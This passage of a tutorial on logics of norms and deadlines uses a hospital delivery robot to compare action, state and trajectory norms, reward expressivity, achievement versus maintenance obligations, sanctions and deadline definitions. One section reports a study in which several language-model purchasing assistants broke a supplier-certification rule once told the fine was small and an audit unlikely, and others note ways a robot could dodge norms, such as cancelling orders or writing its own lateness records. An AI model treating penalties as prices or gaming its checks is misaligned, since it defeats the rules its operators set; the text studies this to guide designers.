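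The definition forbids an action α only if *every* outcome involves a violation, written [α]V, so parking the medicine beside a radiator is permitted as long as the heating might be off. A stricter notion, strong permission, requires that no outcome involves a violation. But if firing a gun is strongly permitted, so is firing it while aiming at the president, because that is one way of firing a gun. Meyer's remedy is to specify which accompanying actions the permission covers.

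The definition also has a loophole, which Ron van der Meyden pointed out, because it considers only the state at the end of a plan. If it is permitted to open a door after killing the president, then it is permitted to kill the president and open the door. In the robot's case, suppose V is true whenever the robot is in the operating area. Entering is forbidden, but entering and then leaving ends in a state without V, so the shortcut that brings the medicine to the ward at 14:16 is permitted. Van der Meyden's solution is to mark each step as permitted or not, and to accept a trajectory only if all its steps are permitted. The designer could also keep V true until somebody has dealt with the violation.

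But if V stays true, too many actions are forbidden. Kulicki and colleagues describe someone with an overdue debt. Any action that leaves the debt overdue leads to a violation, so paying taxes, giving flowers to a neighbour and even repaying part of the debt are all forbidden. Likewise, a robot that is late at 14:31 is forbidden both to drive on towards the ward, since the medicine will still be late a minute later, and to stand still.

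Meyer reports a refinement from 1994 that compares the states before and after an action:

| | No violation afterwards | Violation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No violation before | indifferent | undesirable |
| Violation before | desirable | indifferent |

This removes the absurd prohibitions but makes driving on and standing still both indifferent. To distinguish between them, the designer needs another norm for robots that are already late.

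### Norms on states, and the case for keeping both kinds

A norm on states forbids some states and leaves the rest permitted. The agent can choose how to comply, so the robot can keep the box below 8 °C by driving fast, adding ice or waiting in a cold room. The norm also applies when no forbidden act led to the state. If a porter pushes the switched-off robot into the operating area, the robot has not broken "do not enter", but it is in a forbidden state and somebody has to clean it.

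A norm on states gives no guidance to an agent already in a forbidden state. Kulicki and colleagues use the example of a requirement that a window not be open while the heating is on. If an agent finds the window open and the heating on, a norm on states only classifies the situation as bad. A norm on actions can require that whatever the agent does now must not leave the window open with the heating on, so the agent has to close the window or turn off the heating.

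d'Altan, Meyer and Wieringa (1993), in *An integrated system for ought-to-be and ought-to-do constraints (extended abstract)*, argue that some system specifications need both kinds. They show that one logic can contain both without reducing either to the other, or even assuming any particular relation between them. Meyer adds that the combined model made it possible to prove that earlier informal attempts to reduce what ought to be to what agents ought to do were wrong.

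The two kinds still interact, because actions change states. In the combined logic a negative bank balance, which is a forbidden state, implies an obligation to deposit money. The reasoning is that without a deposit the balance stays negative, so not depositing leads to a violation. Meyer and colleagues work out a longer example from overseas trade. A seller hands goods to a carrier and receives a bill of lading, the document that proves ownership. The norm on states is that if the carrier has the goods, the seller has the bill. Two facts about actions complete the argument:

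1. After the seller hands over the goods, the carrier has them.
2. If the seller has no bill and the carrier does not hand one over, the seller still has none.

It follows that a seller without a bill must not hand over the goods unless the carrier hands over the bill at the same time. A program can derive this norm on actions, so nobody had to write it.

Later the seller passes the bill to a bank, which pays for it. The seller can have an obligation to hand over the bill and yet be forbidden to stop before receiving the money. With a single violation proposition V, keeping the bill and stopping right after handing it over would both lead to V, so Meyer and colleagues label the violation of each norm separately. d'Altan and colleagues note that the designer then has to state how violations of norms on states relate to violations of norms on actions.

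The trade example also suggests why it is better to keep the original norm than to replace it with its consequences. The derived prohibition depends on how goods and documents change hands, so it may need rewriting if the carrier begins to issue bills electronically. The norm on states would not change.

### Colouring states and transitions

Marek Sergot and Robert Craven introduced *coloured transition systems*, models in which every state and every transition is either green (acceptable) or red (unacceptable). In the version by Kulicki and colleagues, the designer writes norms that make certain states or transitions red, and all others are green by default. A transition is an action in a context, so the same action can be green in one situation and red in another.

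Their main example is a construction contract that requires the builder to finish by a deadline and work safely. The model has four states. In s1 the deadline is still ahead and the work is not done. In the other three the deadline has passed: in s2 the work is not done, in s3 it is done, and in s4 it is not done and there has been an accident. Three norms determine the colours. They forbid unsafe actions, states with an accident, and states in which the deadline has passed and the work is not done. So s1 and s3 are green, and s2 and s4 are red.

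Five transitions lead out of s1. Safe work can end in s2 or s3, and unsafe work can end in s2, s3 or s4. The last column of the table adds the *green-green-green constraint*, which requires every green transition from a green state to end in a green state. Equivalently, any transition from a green state to a red state must be red.

| Builder's action | Result | Colour from the norms alone | Colour with the rule |
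|---|---|---|---|
| safe | s3, work done | green | green |
| safe | s2, work not done | green | **red** |
| unsafe | s3, work done | red | red |
| unsafe | s2, work not done | red | red |
| unsafe | s4, accident | red | red |

The rule changes only the second row, where the builder worked safely but was unlucky. Under the rule, the builder in s1 ought to have the work done at the deadline as well as work safely. But the builder can choose only safe or unsafe work, and neither guarantees s3. A logic of "sees to it that" would not give the builder such a duty.

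Two builders can therefore do the same thing in the same situation and end up with transitions of different colours. Kulicki and colleagues touch on this problem when they consider a norm that forbids unsafe actions only if they lead to an accident. Their language can express this norm, but they leave open whether such norms are reasonable. They refer to the principle of "absence of moral luck", which roughly requires that the verdict on an action not depend on how things happen to turn out.

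In earlier work the green-green-green rule was part of the definition, so a model that broke it was not a proper coloured transition system. Kulicki and colleagues made the rule optional by defining a second kind of red, which applies to a transition if a norm makes it red or if it leads from a green state to a red one. They wanted to make the rule's effects explicit and variants easy to add. They still regard the rule as a fundamental principle and expect the second kind of red to be the more interesting one.

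The separation also lets a designer record whether the builder broke a rule about how to work (the first colour) and whether the step ended badly (the second). Someone assigning blame needs the first colour, while someone deciding whether to send another builder needs to know the state. A planner can use the second colour to prefer steps with good results, as long as nobody treats every red step as misconduct.

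The rule applies only to transitions from green states, which avoids the absurd prohibitions on debtors. Kulicki and colleagues give the example of a person who has £10,000 in cash and an overdue debt of £20,000. She can buy a car or repay half the debt. She is in a red state before and after either action, so the rule does not apply and both transitions are green. To make buying the car red, the designer has to add a conditional norm that whoever has an overdue debt and money to spend must use the money to repay the debt.

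They also consider a complementary rule for recovery, under which, if an agent in a red state could take a green transition to a green state, any transition that keeps it in red states is red. This would not help with the car, since neither action clears the debt, and they think the rule might be unsuitable in some cases, particularly with several agents. Two colours cannot show that owing £10,000 is better than owing £20,000. An earlier version by Sergot and Craven ranks states by how well they comply with the norms.

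### Norms that depend on the past

Suppose the hospital forbids handing over morphine to a ward unless a pharmacist has already approved it. On one trajectory the pharmacist approves the order at 14:02, and on another nobody does. On both, the robot is at the ward at 14:20, with the same contents in its box at the same temperature. If the state includes nothing else, both trajectories have reached the same state and handing over the morphine is the same transition on both, so no colouring can make it green on one and red on the other.

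"Deliver within 30 minutes" raises the same difficulty. The robot's state includes the open requests and the time of day. At 14:31 there is an open request from ward 6, but the state does not show when the ward called. The robot is late if the call came at 14:00 but has nine minutes left if it came at 14:10.

One solution is to write norms on trajectories directly. With the temporal operators, the approval norm becomes

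(¬transfer U approved) ∨ G ¬transfer

which is true if no transfer happens before an approval, or no transfer ever happens. Kulicki and colleagues remark that colouring whole paths would be more precise than colouring single transitions, but they do not pursue it.

The other solution is to add memory to the state. For the approval, one bit is enough. It is 0 when a new order arrives and changes to 1 when a pharmacist approves. The designer then marks as red every state in which the morphine is on the ward and the bit is 0. Two details are easy to get wrong:

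- If the bit is not reset for each order, one approval covers every later transfer. The formula above has the same fault.
- If an approval after the transfer can still change the bit, a pharmacist can turn the red state green by signing at 14:40. The bit should record only approvals that come before the transfer.

For the deadline, the designer adds a clock that starts with the request. It needs 33 values: one for "no open request", 31 for the minutes from 0 to 30, and one for "more than 30". States with the last value are red. If the robot uses the time of day for nothing else, the clock replaces it.

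The cost is a larger model. Suppose the robot has 50 possible positions and the box 10 possible temperatures.

| The state includes | Number of states |
|---|---|
| position and temperature | 500 |
| the same and an approval bit | 1,000 |
| the same, the bit and a clock in minutes | 33,000 |
| the same, the bit and a clock in seconds | 1,803,000 |
| the same, the bit and four clocks in minutes, one for each of four wards | 1,185,921,000 |

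Each added clock multiplies the number of states by 33, so four clocks multiply it by about 1.2 million. Not all of these states can occur, but a planner that goes through them one by one soon becomes impractical. Counting in five-minute periods reduces each clock to 8 values and the last total to 4,096,000, but the state no longer records whether the robot has one minute left or four. The table also assumes one open request per ward. If the number of open requests is unlimited, no finite number of clocks is enough.

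Researchers who train agents by reward often put the memory in a *reward machine*, a small automaton that runs alongside the environment and tracks the relevant history. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine keeps just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one, so that standard learning algorithms work again. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an office robot earns 1, 2 and 10 points for completing three tasks in a fixed order. The machine only has to store how many tasks the robot has completed, a number from 0 to 3.

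The agent must have access to the memory. If only the hospital's monitoring software records the approval, the robot cannot tell whether approval was given, so it cannot act differently in the two cases. Memory does not help with a bare "eventually deliver", because no finite trajectory can violate it, so the designer can never mark a state as red.

### What rewards on single steps cannot express

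A designer can also replace colours with numbers. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward after each step and learns to maximise the total, usually with later rewards counting for less. The reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey with a Markov reward. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey in certain environments. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. In another, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state.

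As a hospital version of the second example, suppose the robot should return from the ward by a different route, so as not to disturb the same people twice. Let a and b be the rewards for going out by the corridor and by the lift, and c and d the rewards for coming back by the corridor and by the lift.

| Way out | Way back | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | lift | yes | a + d |
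| lift | corridor | yes | b + c |
| corridor | corridor | no | a + c |
| lift | lift | no | b + d |

The rewards for the two acceptable trips add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. No choice of numbers can therefore give each acceptable trip a higher reward than each unacceptable one. Discounting does not help, because it reduces c and d by the same factor and the two totals stay equal. Colours fail as well, because the acceptable trips together use all four steps, so all four must be green, including every step of the unacceptable trips.

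Adding one bit to the state to record the outbound route solves the problem, because the designer can then make the reward for the return trip depend on that bit. If the state contained the entire history, a reward on the last step could produce any consistent ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. But with two options at each of 30 steps, there are more than a billion histories. Abel and colleagues set history-based rewards aside partly for this reason.

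These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They gave an efficient procedure that, for a known environment, finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them, so a reward that expresses a norm correctly in one hospital may fail in another.

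*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) later considered policies that can depend on history. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) summarises the result as follows: a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth, "temporal γ-indifference". Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that putting the same first step before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them but never reverse it. The round trip breaks this axiom because the lift is the better way back after going out by the corridor but the worse way back after going out by the lift.

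Several rewards together can express more than a single reward. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies can be characterised by a reward with several components. In the round trip, one component could count journeys by corridor and another journeys by lift. Acceptable trips score 1 on both, while the others score 2 on one and 0 on the other, so requiring at least 1 on each separates them without any memory. Abel and Ho list further alternatives to a Markov reward, including constrained objectives and temporal logic, which they class as more expressive.

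### Matching the norm to what it constrains

The hospital's norms constrain different things. Keeping the box cold is naturally a norm on states, because warmth spoils the medicine however it gets in. The 30-minute limit is a norm on trajectories, but adding a clock to the state turns it into a norm on states. For the operating area, the designer may want both a norm on actions ("do not enter") to judge the robot and a norm on states ("no robot in the area") to trigger the cleaning.

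| | Actions | States | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of checking | Easy if the checker sees each step and knows who took it | Easiest: one look at the situation is enough | Hardest: the checker needs a record of the past or added memory |
| Room left to the agent | Little if the norm prescribes an action, more if it only rules one out | Any means of reaching or staying in a permitted state | Any course of events that fits, so earlier steps can determine which later ones are acceptable |
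| Loopholes | A different action with the same bad effect | Harmful means to a permitted state, and brief violations between two checks | Mistakes in the formula, such as one approval that covers every later transfer |
| Blame for bad luck | None if the norm names something the agent controls | Likely if every bad state counts against the agent | Likely if the norm mentions outcomes, none if it mentions only the agent's own actions |

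## Choosing between an obligation to achieve and an obligation to maintain

The hospital's medicine has to reach the ward at some point within the half hour, but the box has to stay cold the whole way. Norm (a) creates *achievement obligations*, which an agent meets by making a condition true at least once before the deadline. Norm (b) creates *maintenance obligations*, which an agent meets only if a condition holds throughout a period.

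*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) defines both kinds of obligation over a trajectory with numbered steps. Suppose an obligation to make p true is in force from step n to step m.

| | Achievement | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| The agent complies if | p is true at one or more of these steps | p is true at all of these steps |
| The agent violates the obligation if | p is false at all of these steps | p is false at one or more of these steps |
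| The record can first show compliance | at the first step where p is true | at step m |
| The record can first show a violation | at step m | at the first step where p is false |

The end of the period therefore has opposite effects on the two obligations. If the medicine is not on the ward by 14:30, the open obligation to deliver it becomes a violation. The robot's obligation to keep the box cold ends once the medicine is on the ward, so the empty box may then warm up. A program that checks both obligations only at the end would miss a box that warmed up on the way and was cold again on arrival.

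An obligation to achieve and an obligation to maintain are the same if the period is a single moment. Governatori calls such obligations *punctual* and takes an example from the Australian telecommunications consumer code of 2012. A company must immediately acknowledge a complaint made by telephone, which is a punctual obligation, but has two working days to acknowledge one made by email, which is an achievement obligation.

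Prohibitions are maintenance obligations. "Stay out of the operating area" requires the robot to be outside at every moment, and the first entry violates it. The telecommunications code likewise forbids a company to chase a disputed debt while it is investigating the customer's complaint. Governatori translated the code's section on complaints into 176 rules and counted 90 different achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations and 5 punctual ones. Most are achievement obligations because answering complaints mainly involves completing tasks. A safety rulebook for a robot would probably contain many more prohibitions.

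### An invoice, a bank balance and a wedding cake

In *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) asked what a designer has to decide besides the kind of obligation. They wrote their examples in a *defeasible* logic, in which a rule applies unless another rule defeats it, so that exceptions are not treated as violations.

| | Invoice | Bank balance | Wedding cake |
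|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | pay within 30 days of receiving it | keep the balance positive for 30 days after opening the account | deliver before the wedding |
| Kind | achievement | maintenance | achievement |
| In force | from day 0 until the customer pays | from day 0 to day 30 | from day 0 to day 12, unless the cake arrives earlier |
| What happens | the customer pays on day 20 | the balance is negative from day 20 | no cake arrives by the wedding on day 12 |
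| Result | no violation | violation on day 20 | violation on day 12 |
| Consequence | none | the bank blocks the account from day 20 | the customer need not pay from day 13 |

Three rules produce the result for the invoice:

1. Receiving an invoice on day t creates an obligation to pay, in force from day t with no end date.
2. If the customer pays while the obligation is in force, it ends the next day.
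3. If the obligation is still in force on day t + 31, there is a violation on that day.

With an invoice on day 0 and a payment on day 20, rule 2 ends the obligation on day 21, so rule 3 produces no violation. Without a payment, rule 3 produces a violation on day 31. A programmer who copies rule 2 exactly as printed will cancel the obligation for day 21 only, and rule 1 can bring it back on day 22. The cancellation has to cover all later days as well.

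The obligation to keep a positive balance needs only two rules, since it already has an end date. One rule creates the obligation for days 0 to 30, and the other produces a violation on any day when the obligation is in force and the balance is not positive. As with the rule about politeness, the number of violations depends on how they are defined. An account overdrawn from day 20 to day 30 yields eleven dated violations under these rules, but only one under Governatori's later definition. A hospital that takes a robot out of service after three violations has to choose between these ways of counting.

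### What remains due after a violation

Some obligations continue after a missed deadline and others end, a difference Governatori and colleagues call *persistence*. A customer who hasn't paid by the thirtieth day still has to pay, but a baker who misses the wedding no longer has to deliver the cake. In their rules, the only difference is that the obligation to pay has no end date, while the obligation to deliver the cake ends on the wedding day. Whether an obligation should persist depends on its purpose. A late painkiller is still useful, so norm (a) should persist for it. A sedative needed before a 15:00 operation is useless at 16:00, and a robot still obligated to bring it would waste a trip.

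Here the designer decides case by case whether an obligation persists. Broersen and Brunel (2008), in *What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow*, instead looked for a logic in which unmet obligations about the future carry over automatically. They had to modify the semantics of a standard combination of temporal and deontic logic to get this property.

Governatori and colleagues combine four choices: achievement or maintenance, obligation or permission, sanction or none, and persistent or not. Of the sixteen combinations they reject seven as senseless. Six of the remaining nine are obligations:

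| | With a sanction | Without a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement, persists after the deadline | pay the invoice, or owe a fine as well | pay the invoice |
| Achievement, ends at the deadline | deliver the cake before the wedding, or lose the payment | arrive before dinner |
| Maintenance, ends with the period | keep the balance positive, or the bank blocks the account | keep the balance positive |

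The other three are permissions, such as a customer's right to return a product within 30 days. Governatori and colleagues also mention a deadline that involves no norm, the 22:05 departure of the last train to Rome. A traveller has to catch it only because they want to go to Rome. Similarly, if the pharmacy closes at 22:00, the robot's planner needs to know that, but the robot does not violate a norm about closing times by arriving at 22:05.

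The typology makes maintenance obligations look simpler than they are. By definition, they cannot persist after the period ends, but a violation usually occurs before then, and the designer has to specify whether the obligation continues afterwards. Under the bank's rules it does, so after the violation on day 20, the customer still ought to have a positive balance on day 21. This makes little sense for the medicine, which is spoiled once the box has reached 8 °C, so the robot should throw it away instead of cooling it again.

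Governatori calls an obligation *perdurant* if it stays in force after its violation. A company that misses the two-working-day deadline for acknowledging an emailed complaint still has to acknowledge it. Of the 90 achievement obligations in the complaints section, Governatori lists only 5 as not perdurant. Persistence is therefore a sensible default for services of this kind, and the designer can mark the exceptions.

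### Sanctions, and fines that work as prices

The bank's sanction takes effect automatically. In the invoice example with a fine, the violation on day 31 instead creates a duty to pay the fine that takes effect the same day. The customer then owes both the invoice and the fine, and paying the fine does not settle the invoice.

As written, the duty to pay the fine has no deadline, so the customer can leave it unpaid without a second violation. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for hospital data with the same gap. In one example, a doctor must share a treatment plan once the laboratory results are ready, but there is no deadline, so by the paper's definition the doctor can never violate the obligation. Governatori and colleagues note that sanctions may need their own deadlines, which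 leads to a "cascade" of obligations. If the fine is due within 14 days, the customer has until day 45 to pay it. If it is still unpaid on day 46, that is a second violation, and the creditor might then go to court. The designer has to end the cascade somewhere, preferably with a step that does not depend on the violator's cooperation.

Governatori writes such cascades as chains. For example, a restaurant with an alcohol licence must display it, and if it does not, it must pay a fine. Governatori distinguishes two standards of compliance. An agent complies strongly if it violates nothing, and weakly if it makes up for every violation as the chain prescribes. Under the weak standard, a restaurant that never displays its licence but always pays the fine is compliant, and so is a delivery robot that is late forty times a day and sends a warning each time.

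This matters for any agent that chooses by comparing penalties. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 5 to a late delivery and 8 to a detour that would avoid it. The planner will always choose to be late. That is what the hospital wants if it meant 5 as a fair penalty for lateness, but not if it meant to forbid lateness, because the planner will deliver late whenever avoiding it carries a penalty above 5.

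People sometimes react to fines in this way. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of them charged parents 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for collecting a child ten or more minutes late. The average number of late pick-ups there rose from 8 a week to about 16 and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in week 17. The other four centres saw no such rise. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had earlier feared an unspecified consequence, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. They do not expect every fine to have this effect, and a very large one would presumably keep parents punctual. In later survey experiments, people responded to fines by planning to be late less often.

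Some language models show the effect too. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to buy from a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. In one version, the researchers also told the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. If "unlikely" means one chance in ten, breaking the rule saves $2,400 and costs an average of $240 in fines.

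| Model | Chose a certified supplier, no fine mentioned | With the small fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and four others | 100% | 100% |

The remaining three models fell by between 4 and 12 points. Both cost and the wording of the norm affected the results. When the instructions presented the rule as optional but said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, buying uncertified goods no longer paid, yet Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier in only 18 per cent of trials. A designer who tells an agent about a sanction should therefore also make clear that paying it does not make the violation acceptable, and test the particular model.

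Another remedy is a sanction that the agent cannot pay off. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, studied a large increase in speeding penalties in Queensland, Australia. Higher fines alone reduced reoffending only slightly. Where drivers also received more penalty points, which accumulate, reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points. But drivers facing more penalty points also became more likely to name somebody else as the driver. A hospital could adapt the points system by requiring human approval for a robot's routes after its third late delivery. It would then need reliable records of which robot was late, especially if the robots write the records themselves.

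### Doing it too early

Governatori calls an obligation *preemptive* if an agent can meet it before it comes into force. Suppose the robot leaves a box of painkillers on ward 6 at 13:50, and the ward requests painkillers at 14:00. If the obligation to deliver them is preemptive, the earlier delivery meets it. Under an Australian law against money laundering, for example, a person can file certain reports about moving cash at any time before the movement. Other obligations are non-preemptive. Nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it, and the restaurant cannot pay its fine in advance and then hide the licence. Of the 90 achievement obligations in the complaints section, 41 are preemptive and 49 are not.

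For a non-preemptive obligation, a program looks for p from step n, when the obligation comes into force. The only change for a preemptive obligation is that the program also looks at all earlier steps. This can be too permissive, because a delivery of painkillers last March would then count. If the ward only needs to *have* painkillers, a better test is whether it has them at some moment between the request and the deadline. The 13:50 delivery passes this test if nobody has used up the painkillers.

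A monitor also has to classify early performance. Akaichi and colleagues describe a doctor who must sign a patient's report within 12 hours after the patient leaves hospital. Their system counts the obligation as fulfilled only if the doctor signs within those 12 hours, and as violated only if the doctor signs late or not at all. If the doctor signs an hour before the patient leaves, the obligation expires after the 12 hours and is neither fulfilled nor violated.

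Early performance can be a nuisance because storage costs money and fresh food spoils. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira (2010), in *Directed Deadline Obligations in Agent-Based Business Contracts*, note that the United Nations convention on international sales lets a buyer refuse goods that arrive before the agreed date. They therefore add a *liveline*, the earliest acceptable time, so that a supplier has to deliver between the liveline and the deadline.

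### Letting the other party decide

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira also question whether a missed deadline should automatically count as a violation. The sales convention lets a buyer give a late seller more time, and in some cases lets the seller deliver late at its own expense. Their *directed* obligations have a bearer and a *counterparty* to whom the bearer owes performance. When the deadline passes, the system records only that the bearer missed it. The counterparty can then wait, ask for compensation or denounce the failure. The bearer can still meet the obligation by performing before a denunciation, but once the counterparty denounces the failure, the obligation is violated and late performance no longer counts.

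Their sample contract combines flexible deadlines with automatic penalties. The supplier must deliver 3 to 5 days after an order, at 7.5 per unit, and the buyer must pay within 30 days of delivery or owe an extra 10 per cent. If the buyer orders 100 units on day 0 and the goods arrive late, on day 7, the supplier has still met its obligation as long as the buyer has not objected. The buyer then owes 750 by day 37. If it misses that date, it owes another 75 by day 67, even if nobody denounces the missed payment.

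In their model, a buyer should denounce when it gains more from a violation than from late performance. Suppose the goods are worth 900 to the buyer on the last permitted day and lose 20 in value each day after that. After paying 750, the buyer gains 150 if the goods arrive on time, 110 if they are two days late and 90 if they are three days late. If the buyer would gain 100 by cancelling and buying elsewhere, it should wait two days and denounce on the third.

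This would help the hospital because a nurse could tell the robot that 14:45 is fine. But if the ward were too busy to complain, every late delivery would count as a fulfilled obligation. The hospital should therefore record missed deadlines even when the ward forgives them. It should also limit what a counterparty can forgive, because a nurse can reasonably extend a delivery time, but warm medicine is unsafe whether or not the nurse objects.

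### Whether maintenance is a kind of achievement

Broersen, in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, argues that a logic needs only achievement obligations, because it can rewrite maintenance in terms of them. Let O(ρ ≤ δ) be the obligation to achieve ρ before δ occurs or at the same moment. To maintain φ until a relief condition ψ is then to achieve ψ before φ fails:

maintain φ until ψ = O(ψ ≤ ¬φ)

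"Keep the box cold until delivery" becomes "deliver before the box warms". The robot's journeys give a simple test.

| Trajectory | "Keep the box cold until delivery" | "Deliver before the box warms" |
|---|---|---|
| The robot arrives at 14:24 with the box at 7 °C | complies | complies |
| The box reaches 8 °C at 14:32 and the robot arrives at 14:35 | violation at 14:32 | violation at 14:32 |
| The robot keeps adding ice and never delivers | no violation | no violation |

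The last row is correct for the second wording, even though in ordinary English that wording suggests that the robot has to deliver. Broersen's obligation does not require δ ever to occur, and if the box never warms, the moment by which the robot must have delivered never comes. The two forms therefore agree on all three trajectories, including the time of the violation.

The two forms of obligation do not always lead a planner to act in the same way. A planner that searches for any trajectory without a violation will get the same answer from both. Many planners, however, take the condition to be achieved as a goal. Given O(delivered ≤ ¬cold), such a planner sends the robot to the ward, even if the ward has asked it to wait and there is plenty of ice. The result is worse for norm (c), which requires the robot to stay out of the operating area until it goes out of service. Rewritten as an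 obligation to achieve, the norm requires the robot to go out of service before entering the operating area, and a planner that adopted this as a goal would switch the robot off.

Broersen recognises that an agent can comply either by bringing about ρ in time or by holding off δ, and calls the obligation a true deadline only if the agent cannot avoid δ. The rewriting helps in that case. If the robot carries no ice, the box will reach 8 °C at 14:32 whatever the robot does, so "deliver by 14:32" is a more useful instruction than "keep the box cold". If the robot can cool the box, the planner should receive the original wording.

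Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, treat maintenance as a separate kind of commitment for a different reason. In a commitment, one agent, the debtor, owes something to another. If a gardener commits to keeping a lawn green and a brown patch appears, the gardener has not permanently failed, and is expected to water the lawn until it is green again. "The lawn is always green" cannot express this, because one brown day makes it permanently false.

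In their account, maintaining a condition means preventing it from becoming false or, if it does, making it true again. The debtor can act *reactively*, after a lapse, or *proactively*, when it foresees one. Their main example is an engine manufacturer that commits to keeping an airline's engine running until the contract expires. When the engine fails, the commitment moves into a state that requires a response, and the manufacturer adopts the achievement goal of repairing it. After the repair, the commitment returns to its normal state and the manufacturer resumes monitoring the engine. This cycle can repeat any number of times until the contract ends.

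This shows that many duties of upkeep are not violated by the first lapse. It does not refute Broersen's equivalence, which concerns strict maintenance, where the first lapse is a violation. A designer could try to express the less strict duties as achievement obligations, with each lapse triggering a duty to repair. Telang and colleagues leave explicit time to future work, so the designer would have to add a time limit for each repair, say 48 hours. Even then, an engine that repeatedly runs for 72 hours, fails, and takes 47 hours to repair would never break the limit, although it would be idle about 40 per cent of the time. The airline therefore also needs a cap on total downtime, or a duty to prevent foreseeable failures.

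The choice between the strict and the repairable form depends on whether a repair restores what was lost. Grass grows back, so a lapse can trigger a repair. Repair is impossible once medicine has spoiled, so the first lapse has to count as a violation, and a robot that reacts only at 8 °C is too late. The proactive part of Telang and colleagues' account is the useful one for the box, because the robot should add ice while the box is still cold.

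### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to write a continuing duty as a single event. Suppose a designer turns "keep the ward supplied" into "deliver painkillers by Monday at 08:00". The robot brings 20 doses, the ward uses 4 a day, and by Saturday there are none left, but the robot has met its only obligation. The norm should require at least 4 doses on the ward at all times. To help the planner, the designer can add a norm that requires a delivery within a day whenever the stock falls to 8. At 4 doses a day, the new supply arrives before the stock drops below the minimum.

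Prohibitions can have the same problem. "Be out of the operating area by 15:00", written as an achievement obligation, allows the robot to leave at 14:50 and return at 14:55, since it has been outside once. Results that have to last can cause a similar problem. A robot that locks the medicine cabinet at 17:55 has met an obligation to have it locked by 18:00, even if it unlocks the cabinet a minute later. The hospital needs an achievement obligation to lock the cabinet by 18:00 and a maintenance obligation to keep it locked from then until morning.

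An agent can also violate a maintenance obligation as soon as the obligation begins. If the box is at 12 °C when the robot loads the medicine, the robot violates norm (b) before it has a chance to cool the box. The designer should require the robot to cool the box before loading, and should have the maintenance obligation begin at loading. The agent also should not control the event that ends the obligation. If norm (b) ran "until delivery or cancellation" and the robot could cancel orders, it could cancel at 14:31, a minute before the box reached 8 °C, and never violate the norm.

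## Stating the deadline

So far the notation O(ρ ≤ δ) has stood for an obligation to achieve ρ no later than the moment δ occurs. In 2004 Jan Broersen, Frank Dignum, Virginia Dignum and John-Jules Meyer defined this obligation exactly in branching-time logic. The deadline condition δ can be anything that becomes true at some moment, including an event, such as the start of the doctor's round, or a time, such as 14:30.

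The definition describes the one course of events that the obligation excludes:

O(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬ρ U (¬ρ ∧ δ ∧ ¬Viol))

In words, there is no future on which δ arrives, ρ has never been achieved, and the model records no violation at that moment. Suppose ward 6 has to have its medicine before the doctor's round begins. At 14:00 there are four possible futures:

| Medicine arrives | Round begins | What the definition requires |
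|---|---|---|
| 14:24 | 14:30 | nothing |
| 14:30 | 14:30 | nothing |
| 14:35 | 14:30 | Viol is true at 14:30 |
| never | never | nothing |

The obligation is in force at 14:00 if the model marks a violation at 14:30 on the third future. On the fourth, the doctor cancels the round, so the robot never misses the deadline. This is a weakness of the definition if the robot can influence whether δ occurs. The definition also covers every occurrence of δ, not only the first. If a second round begins at 18:00 and the medicine is still missing, the model must mark a violation then too, so the duty continues after the first missed round.

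### What follows from a deadline

If the robot ought to bring the medicine before the round, it also ought to bring the medicine or a newspaper before the round: O(ρ ≤ δ) implies O((ρ ∨ χ) ≤ δ). This follows because if neither arrives in time, the medicine doesn't, so any violation of the second obligation also violates the first. This is a version with deadlines of Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. The implication causes little trouble in a monitor, because a robot that brings only the newspaper still violates the original obligation.

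Deadlines work the other way round, since narrowing δ weakens the obligation. If the medicine has to arrive before any round, it has to arrive before any round led by the senior doctor. With clock times, "due by 14:30" ought to imply "due by 15:00", but it does not if δ is "it is exactly 14:30". If the medicine is missing, there is then a violation at 14:30 but possibly none at 15:00. The inference works if the designer writes δ as "it is 14:30 or later", because any time from 15:00 onwards is also 14:30 or later. With this wording, Viol also stays true from 14:30 until the medicine arrives.

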